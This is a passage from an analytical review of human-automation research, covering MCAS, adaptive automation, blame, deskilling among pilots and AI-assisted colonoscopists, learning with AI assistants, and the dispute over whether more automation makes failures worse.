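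Ethiopia's 2022 final report blamed MCAS. The American and French investigators who took part agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust as the aircraft gained speed. Both findings can be true, since the crew had the authority to take control back from MCAS but lost the ability to do so, partly because of the aircraft's design and partly because of its speed.

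Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event. Boeing also limited the system's authority over the stabiliser so that pilots can counteract it with the column alone. This limit is a more useful safeguard than a switch that pilots may not think to use.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

With adaptable automation, the person decides when a task passes between them and the machine, while with adaptive automation the machine decides. A pilot who switches on the autopilot because he is busy is using adaptable automation. If the computer took over because it detected that he was busy, that would be adaptive automation.

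An adaptive system needs a rule for when to switch control, and Inagaki describes three kinds. The system can respond to a particular event, such as an incoming missile. It can measure the person's performance, or signs of workload such as heart rate and pupil size. Or it can use a model to predict when the person will be overloaded. Events are the easiest to detect, but an event that overwhelms one operator may be easy for another. Measurements account for these differences, but may arrive after performance has already suffered.

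William Rouse, an early advocate of adaptive systems, noted that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. This is an argument for having the machine start the transfer, and experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support it. Tired participants were less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them, and leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload rose suddenly. But in one experiment people managed a second task better if they chose when to automate tracking, and in another, letting the computer choose had a slight disadvantage. Leaving the choice to people seems to work best when they can anticipate the extra work.

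Adaptive systems can also return tasks to people to keep them involved. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, some participants monitored an automated task throughout, while others took over and did it by hand for ten minutes midway through. Afterwards, the second group were better at detecting the automation's failures. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should run the plant by hand for part of each shift, at least as a way to keep them attentive.

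People may perform worse at first when they take a task back from automation. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, call this initial drop "automation deficit". Twenty people tracked an enemy aircraft while classifying other targets, and the computer took over the classification whenever tracking became difficult. The experimenters compared people's responses just after they resumed classifying with those a minute later. As predicted, the deficit was smaller with a display of moving symbols that people could touch than with a table and keypad. But direct touch could also harm the tracking task, and only five people used each of the four displays.

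Parasuraman and colleagues looked for the same decline in performance after a return to manual control in a separate experiment, reported with their complacency study. Eighteen people alternated between ten minutes of doing three flight tasks by hand and ten minutes with one of the tasks automated, while six others had no automation. Automating one task improved performance on the others in several cases, though the benefit shrank with practice. Performance after the return to manual control was not significantly worse than before. With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget a skill.

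Much faster switching does cause problems. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. A system that responds to every small change in heart rate could produce such cycles. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum time between transfers, though this sometimes leaves the task with the wrong party for longer.

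### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nominal overseer of an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little control over. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

The Tempe prosecution partly fits Elish's description. Uber's decisions contributed to the crash, but only the operator faced charges. The operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so blaming her was not a mistake in itself, but Elish's objection is stronger against blaming her alone.

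The two types of aircraft accident had different legal outcomes. In 2003 a court in Nagoya held China Airlines liable for the crash of flight 140 and cleared Airbus. After the MAX accidents, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the regulator. Investigators and courts can look beyond the crew's actions, and may be more likely to when a second crash reveals the same design problem.

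Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed people about hypothetical crashes of cars in which one driver, human or machine, had control and the other could intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. This supports Elish's claim for cases such as Tempe, where both the car and its operator failed.

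Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found the opposite bias. Their participants judged crashes caused by automation more harshly than similar crashes caused by a person. The studies used different scenarios, so their findings do not flatly contradict each other. The crashes were also invented, and participants knew exactly who had done what. After a real crash, the manufacturer often holds the records needed to establish who did what.

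## Losing skills that automation has taken over

The authority to take over is of little use to an operator who can no longer do the task. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills that automation kept them from practising, and later writers call this loss deskilling. Strictly, the term covers only skills that a person once had. A pilot who trained on highly automated aircraft may instead never have learned to fly well by hand. Another may still have the skill but fly badly for a minute because he was out of the loop when the autopilot disconnected.

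An accident report can rarely tell these cases apart, because all it records is a poor takeover. Tests could.

| Test | Lost the skill | Never acquired it | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using automation | Good | Poor | Good |
| Later, working by hand from the start | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Later, taking over suddenly from automation | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Training needed afterwards | A refresher | A full course | None in the skill itself |

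To fill in this table, researchers would train people to the same standard, then randomly assign half to use automation for a year or more while the other half kept working by hand. They would test both groups at the start and the end, both with and without having to take over suddenly. They would also test a group of beginners who used the automation from their first day, to see how much skill they failed to develop. Few airlines or hospitals would let researchers decide how their staff work for a year, and nobody appears to have run the full experiment.

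Some of the evidence on skill loss comes from experiments in which researchers controlled who practised or who used the automation. Some comes from correlational studies, which compared groups or periods that also differed in other ways. The rest is anecdotal and comes from people's own accounts, which are plentiful. For example, people say that calculators have ruined their mental arithmetic, and some of the Tesla drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed for a 2022 study felt uneasy in a car without Autopilot. But a driver could feel uneasy without having lost any skill.

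### How fast skills fade

Experiments on forgetting long predate concern about automation. In 1958 Ammons and colleagues reported one in which 300 people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. Thirty people from each half came back after each of five intervals: a day, a month, six months, a year and two years. After one or two years away, people did worse at first than at the end of their practice, but they recovered in about 15 minutes.

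Such a quick recovery suggests that they had forgotten little. *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill* (Douglas Ammons, 1988), a master's thesis, describes 13 people who returned to a tracking task an average of 15.5 years after first practising it. A comparison group of matching age had the same amount of practice and was retested after one week. Ammons concluded that the apparent loss at the first retest came from the way rest and continuous testing affect performance, not from a decay of learning. The distinction matters for theory and training, but less for an emergency like that of flight 447, which left no time for a 15-minute warm-up.

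People forget procedures made up of separate steps faster than they lose tracking skill. One likely reason is that a person tracking a target sees each error at once and can correct it, whereas someone who forgets a step may get no sign that anything is missing. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested this difference by training people to fly on instruments and retesting them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises their finding that people who had learned the hand-eye skills well kept them, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

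American licensing rules reflect the same difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

This evidence comes from experiments in which people stopped doing the task altogether, whereas an airline pilot is in the cockpit every week. A pilot who checks the computer's route against a chart and works out the descent himself still practices some of the skills that the automation has taken over, but one who only programs the route and waits may not.

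### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested which of these descriptions fits working pilots. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of 17,844 hours' experience. Each pilot spent about five hours in a full-motion simulator. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

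The 16 pilots flew some parts of the route with the autopilot, some by hand with guidance from the flight director, and some by hand with only the basic instruments. All of them said they had practised the last kind of flying a good deal in early training, but only two still did it at least sometimes.

The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot and 7 of 48 with the basic instruments. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and 5 of 48 with the basic instruments. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate decline. They struggled most clearly when they had to abandon the landing and climb away. In those busy few minutes, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of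 the two manual conditions.

Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the programmed route by itself, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. The pilots had all trained to do this but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
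| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of these errors or missing an altitude. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. They evidently remembered how to work the radio equipment, but they had more difficulty keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

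The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments. The experimenters disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed something odd, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they had on flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four times or more, and one did so 13 times.

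Deskilling is the most plausible explanation for the navigation errors. Being out of the loop cannot explain them, because the pilots were navigating for themselves throughout. Lack of early training is also unlikely, if the pilots remember it accurately, although three of the 16 did not recall much training with puzzling instruments. But nobody had tested these pilots when they were newly trained, and the experiment had no comparison group who had spent their careers without flight management computers. Some of the pilots may always have made such errors at an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful copilot.

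Casner and colleagues also wanted to know whether pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that the less attentive pilots had lost more skill because they had stopped routinely following the flight. But this evidence is correlational and comes from one day in a simulator, not years of airline flying, so these pilots may have made more errors because they concentrated poorly that day, without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

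Comparisons between pilots with more and less practice also suggest that skills fade without use, but they are no easier to interpret. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues related how well airline pilots handled the aircraft to their recent flying. They found some loss of skill but few errors that would have mattered in operation. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, so practice may not explain the difference.

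Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings in a year. However, the two groups flew aircraft of different types and weight classes. Even with identical aircraft, the comparison could not show whether the long-haul pilots had lost skill, had never had as much practice, or just needed a few landings to warm up. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same pilots before and after they moved to long-haul flying, then again after some practice.

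### Doctors on days without AI

A study of Polish doctors became the best-known evidence of deskilling by AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

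Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

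| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

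A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been working faster, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. They also did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would be expected if those early rates were partly due to chance.

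The results with AI make it harder to attribute the fall to deskilling alone. If only unassisted skill had declined, one would expect detection with AI to be at least as high as before, but doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, because their control groups included doctors whose unassisted performance had suffered from using it. A change in the patients or the workload would be a simpler explanation, since it would lower detection both with and without AI.

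Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors had been qualified for nearly 28 years on average and still did almost half their examinations without AI. Nothing in the retention research suggests that people with this much practice forget how to find adenomas in three months. The researchers proposed that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI is off. If so, the doctors would still have the skill but use it less carefully, and an unannounced check of their work might restore performance faster than retraining.

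*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as a reason for further research. The finding does not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

A later, larger study from Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

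| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither the more experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but after adjustment the researchers found no lasting gain.

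This result weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed any decline in finding smaller growths. The less experienced doctors were gaining ordinary experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither the Norwegian study nor the Polish one had a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so both provide correlational evidence about AI's effect on skill.

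### Learning a skill with AI help

The experimental evidence is stronger for people who have not yet acquired a skill, because researchers can easily assign beginners to learn with or without help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

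The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill particularly needed for supervising an AI programmer. People without AI encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find and fix errors.

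The AI did not save significant time on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But all 26 people with AI finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant. Four people who handed over all the coding were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Four who kept asking the AI to find or check their errors took 31 minutes and averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. In that case, telling others to copy them would help less than the scores suggest.

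The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had picked up in an hour, not what they would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that do the coding with fewer questions from the user, but they did not test one. Their result concerns skills that people never acquired, so it is not evidence that experienced programmers forget what they know.

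Other trials show that the effect depends on what the assistant does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them and gives most weight to those that randomised the form of help. In one (Bastani et al., 2025), about 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised mathematics. Pupils with a standard GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without the tutor. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no clear deficit in the exam, though the trial could not rule out a small one.

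AI help can also improve unaided performance. In a 2026 trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without the assistant, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. As in the programming study, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the trial is better evidence that access helped than of why it helped.

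These results are relevant to Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators, because a beginner who lets the machine take over may have no skill to refresh. Casner and colleagues raise the same concern about pilots. Their finding that hand-flying skill lasts applies to people who first mastered it, and may not hold if airlines cut back on hand-flying in early training.

### Does practice prevent the loss?

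Regulators mainly recommend more practice. In 2017, the FAA issued a non-binding safety alert asking airlines to "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow. It suggested that pilots at least periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. In 2022, the FAA issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which included guidance on manual flying in training and in service.

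The retention experiments give this advice some support, since well-learned tracking skill comes back after a few minutes' practice. They do not show how often a pilot needs to practise, and apparently no controlled study has compared airlines that follow the advice with airlines that don't. The advice also mainly concerns handling the aircraft, the skill that Casner's pilots had kept best. A pilot who flies by hand but follows the flight director and the computer's route gets little practice in scanning the instruments and none in working out where the aircraft is. Casner and colleagues recommend also turning the flight director off, and practising navigation and fault diagnosis more often.

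Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in the air, but the benefit depends on which failures the instructors choose. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with any of the three faults than pilots who did not. The experiment compared seven pilots with nine, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for others. They suggest that cheaper computer-based simulators could keep the cognitive skills sharp. The study they cite measured how well such training transfers to flying, so it is better evidence about learning a skill than about keeping it.

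Parasuraman's 1996 experiment supports planned periods of manual work as a way to keep people attentive, but it did not test whether such periods preserve skill. The Polish centres provide some evidence on this over a longer period. Their doctors regularly worked days without AI, and detection fell on those days. If AI caused the fall, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

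## Whether more automation makes its failures worse

If people lose awareness and practice because a machine does part of their job, they should lose more of both when the machine does more of it. Human factors researchers call this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is how much the machine does, counting both how late in the task it acts and how much authority it has. As this degree rises, people and machine together should perform better while the automation works, and people should perform worse when it fails. Proponents usually add that workload falls, and that operators recover poorly from failures because they have lost situation awareness.

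To test whether more automation makes its failures worse, an experiment needs at least two degrees of automation and a failure in each. Comparing automation only with manual work is not enough.

### Pooling ranks from 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had compared two or more degrees of automation. They used the stages and levels described earlier to decide which system in each experiment was more automated. A hospital computer that diagnoses patients, for example, becomes more automated if it also recommends a treatment (a later stage), or if it gives only one diagnosis instead of several (a higher level within the same stage). Doing both makes it more automated still. But nobody can say whether a computer that makes the diagnosis entirely by itself is more or less automated than one that gives weak support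 for both diagnosis and treatment. None of the 18 experiments required such a comparison.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked manual control 0, the least automated system 1, the next 2, and so on. They then ranked the results within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

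Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ. Of the three pairs of conditions, two agree with the prediction, none contradicts it, and one is tied. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of contradictions, divided by the square root of the number of pairs times the number of untied pairs. Here it is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues averaged tau across experiments, weighting each equally.

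| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no relation |
| Performance on returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no relation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 2 higher, 4 no relation |

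The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. The decline in performance when people return to manual control is statistically significant but comes from only nine experiments, and the result for awareness is at the conventional limit for significance. The evidence on workload is weaker than the published p-value of 0.056 suggests, because the t statistic reported with it, −1.28, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11 for 12 experiments, even in a one-tailed test.

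These averages measure how consistently the rankings agree, not how large the effects are. A system that saves one second counts as much as one that halves the error rate, if both differences are significant. An experiment with too few participants to detect a real effect contributes a zero, as if there were no effect. Onnasch and colleagues chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and they would have had to discard many of the others.

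Including manual control in the rankings is another problem, because a high average can come partly from the benefit of having any automation at all. If three automated systems all do better than manual control but do not differ from each other, tau is 3 / √(6 × 3), or 0.71, even though adding more automation after the first step made no difference.

The measure of awareness also varied between experiments. Some asked people about the situation, but in others Onnasch and colleagues treated missed failures and acceptance of wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. Flach objected to the same inference in accident reports. Because the figure partly counts these errors as lost awareness, it is poor evidence that lost awareness causes them.

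### The proposed boundary

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the largest change comes when automation goes from informing a decision to making it. They separately analyzed six experiments that compared automated information analysis with automated action selection. In these experiments, the average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for returning to manual control.

Like Endsley and Kiris, Onnasch and colleagues attributed this to the benefit of choosing for oneself. Endsley and Kiris had concluded that an intermediate level of automation was best, but Onnasch and colleagues found no level that gave the benefits of automation without the costs. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual control was a serious concern.

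The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance on returning to manual control, with taus of −0.82 and −1.00, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. The boundary also came from a search for factors that might explain why the experiments differed, so it needs a test on new data.

A designer might instead keep the high degree of automation and make its workings easier to see. In a talk for NASA, Wickens proposed that such transparency supports awareness and so reduces the harm from failures. The 2014 analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it included too few experiments to rule out an effect.

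### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four, whose participants were pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel. Only the pilots performed better in routine conditions with more automation, and people in one of the military experiments performed worse. None of the experiments that measured awareness found a decline. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual control, and it found no effect. This is too little evidence to support or reject the lumberjack effect for professionals.

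Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, online in 2019. Licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. They used a computerised procedure system to carry out test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure. The four conditions were manual work and three degrees of automation of the procedure. Eight crews worked in each condition, in a counterbalanced order. During the tests a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

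Crews' handling of the failure did not differ significantly between conditions, and their awareness of the plant improved as automation increased. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse and known less about the plant. The researchers measured awareness with IPAQ, a questionnaire that asked operators how important particular plant readings were in the current situation.

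*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002 at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between levels of automation. In their own ratings, however, operators reported more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop when there was more automation. The degrees of freedom in the analysis suggest that about 22 operators gave these ratings.

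The same slides describe three other studies in nuclear simulators. In an experiment in France, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The statistics imply that it had only six participants, who were mostly engineers and worked alone. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when equipment failed. The researchers found 17 occasions when a crew had probably been out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. This experiment did not vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether crews would have done better with less.

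The third study raises doubts about whether anyone can rank automation in a working plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could justify almost any classification, depending on whether they measured the number of automatic actions, their duration or the amount of manual work. According to an FAA report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines also began with policies that ranked automation in fixed levels, but they dropped the ranking because pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and other functions in ways that do not fit it.

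### Did the nuclear study test a failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in 2020 with five criticisms.

Their strongest criticism was that the nuclear study tested the wrong kind of failure, because a plant valve broke while the procedure system kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid may help more. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop, recommend a wrong step or fail to report something important. The nuclear study therefore does not show how well the crews would have managed without the system.

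They also objected that IPAQ measures the wrong kind of knowledge. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and may know it from training rather than from watching the plant. The first point is sound, but the second does less to explain the results, because the same crews worked with different degrees of automation and presumably had the same training throughout. More automated procedures may have drawn the crews' attention to the important readings, which would be a benefit but would not prove that they knew what those readings were.

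Wickens and colleagues also thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than one standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a moderate decline in how crews handled the valve, but low power does not explain why awareness went up.

The fourth criticism was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' ratings, the one result that fitted the lumberjack effect. The ratings deserve attention, but people can find a system awkward and still perform well with it. The performance measures did not confirm a problem. Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It could still have tested just the prediction about failures if the procedure system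 had failed.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and maintained that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the lumberjack effect. The nuclear study supports this claim better than it supports the stronger claim that the effect does not occur.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the valve turned into one about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had said too little about which failures are suitable for testing these predictions. A definition that is too narrow or too broad limits what a model of human performance can explain. They used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition and proposed a classification of failures.

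The table shows how much depends on the definition.

| What goes wrong | Example | How researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| The automation stops | The expert system in Endsley and Kiris's experiment | As a return to manual control, in the 2014 analysis |
| The automation gives wrong advice or misses a problem | The monitoring aid in Skitka's simulator | As lost awareness if people did not notice, in the 2014 analysis |
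| The automation works as designed, but people expect something else | The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 | As lost awareness if it led to a mode error, in the 2014 analysis |
| The equipment fails while the automation works | The valve in the nuclear simulator | As the failure, in Jamieson and Skraaning's study |

If only the first row counts, the lumberjack effect is easy to test but hardly applies to Asiana flight 214, where the autothrottle never broke down. If all four count, researchers are combining situations in which more automation could plausibly have opposite effects. It may help with a stuck valve but hurt when the expert system stops, so an average across both would be useless to a designer.

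The journal published several commentaries, including one by Endsley, and a rejoinder. Some commentators wanted to look beyond the automated device. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed failures within a system of several people and machines. This view suits a control room, where one operator may notice what another has missed, but makes it harder to say which component failed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, saw limits to the concept of automation failure once the system's boundaries expand, and favoured allowing more than one definition.

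Other papers focus more on what practitioners can do. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but an accident or incident still follows. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues note that Skraaning and Jamieson classified failures by their visible symptoms to help trainers design scenarios, and offer a complementary classification based on whether people are using skills, rules or knowledge.

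Researchers could settle much of the original disagreement with an experiment, without agreeing on a definition. They would have licensed crews work with two or more degrees of procedure automation and measure how well each crew performed while the automation worked. In some sessions the procedure system would then stop or recommend a wrong step, and in others a valve would stick. Just before each failure, the crew would answer freeze-probe questions about the plant's current state. The main difficulty would be finding enough licensed operators.

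Existing experiments moderately support both halves of the lumberjack effect for novices doing simple tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may be useful for simple work. For experts in complex plants, the effect is neither established nor refuted, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to such settings an open question. The nuclear study suggests that designers should not expect more automation to make crews worse at handling every kind of fault.

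### When more automation stops paying

Even where the lumberjack effect is real, more automation may be the better choice if failures are rare enough. Suppose a plant can buy one of two systems. System A diagnoses problems and leaves the operators to choose and carry out the response. System B also chooses and carries out the response. In a shift when the automation works, mistakes and delays cost £300 with A and £200 with B. In a shift when it fails, they cost £20,000 with A and £70,000 with B, because the operators recover less well from B's failures.

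If each system fails in a fraction *p* of shifts, B saves £100 in the other shifts and costs an extra £50,000 in those. It is cheaper on average when

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 50,000

which gives *p* < 100 / 50,100, or one failure in 501 shifts. In general, if the routine gain is *G* and the extra loss from a failure is *D*, more automation pays as long as *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *D*).

| Failure rate of both systems | Average cost per shift with A | Average cost per shift with B | Cheaper system |
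|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | £304 | £214 | B |
| 1 in 1,000 | £320 | £270 | B |
| 1 in 501 | £339 | £339 | Equal |
| 1 in 250 | £379 | £479 | A |
| 1 in 100 | £497 | £898 | A |

The two systems may fail at different rates. B does more, so it may have more ways to fail. If A fails once in 1,000 shifts and B once in 500, A costs £320 per shift and B costs £340, so the plant should buy A. If B fails less often than A, the comparison shifts in B's favour.

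The loss from a failure may also depend on how rare failures are, because operators who have not had to take over for years may do so less well than those who took over last month. If B fails once in 1,000 shifts, it remains cheaper only while each failure costs less than about £120,000. As with the pasteuriser, the plant could not tell from a short record which row of the table applied. It would need about 1,500 consecutive shifts without a failure, or 16 months at three shifts a day, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 501 shifts.

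The correlations in the 2014 analysis show only the direction of each effect, not the values of *G* and *D*. A designer of a simple task for novices has reason to expect both to be positive, but has to measure them. For licensed crews in a complex plant, even the sign of *D* is uncertain. If *D* were zero, any routine gain would justify the more automated system, whatever the failure rate.

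## Whether sharing control avoids the problems of trading it

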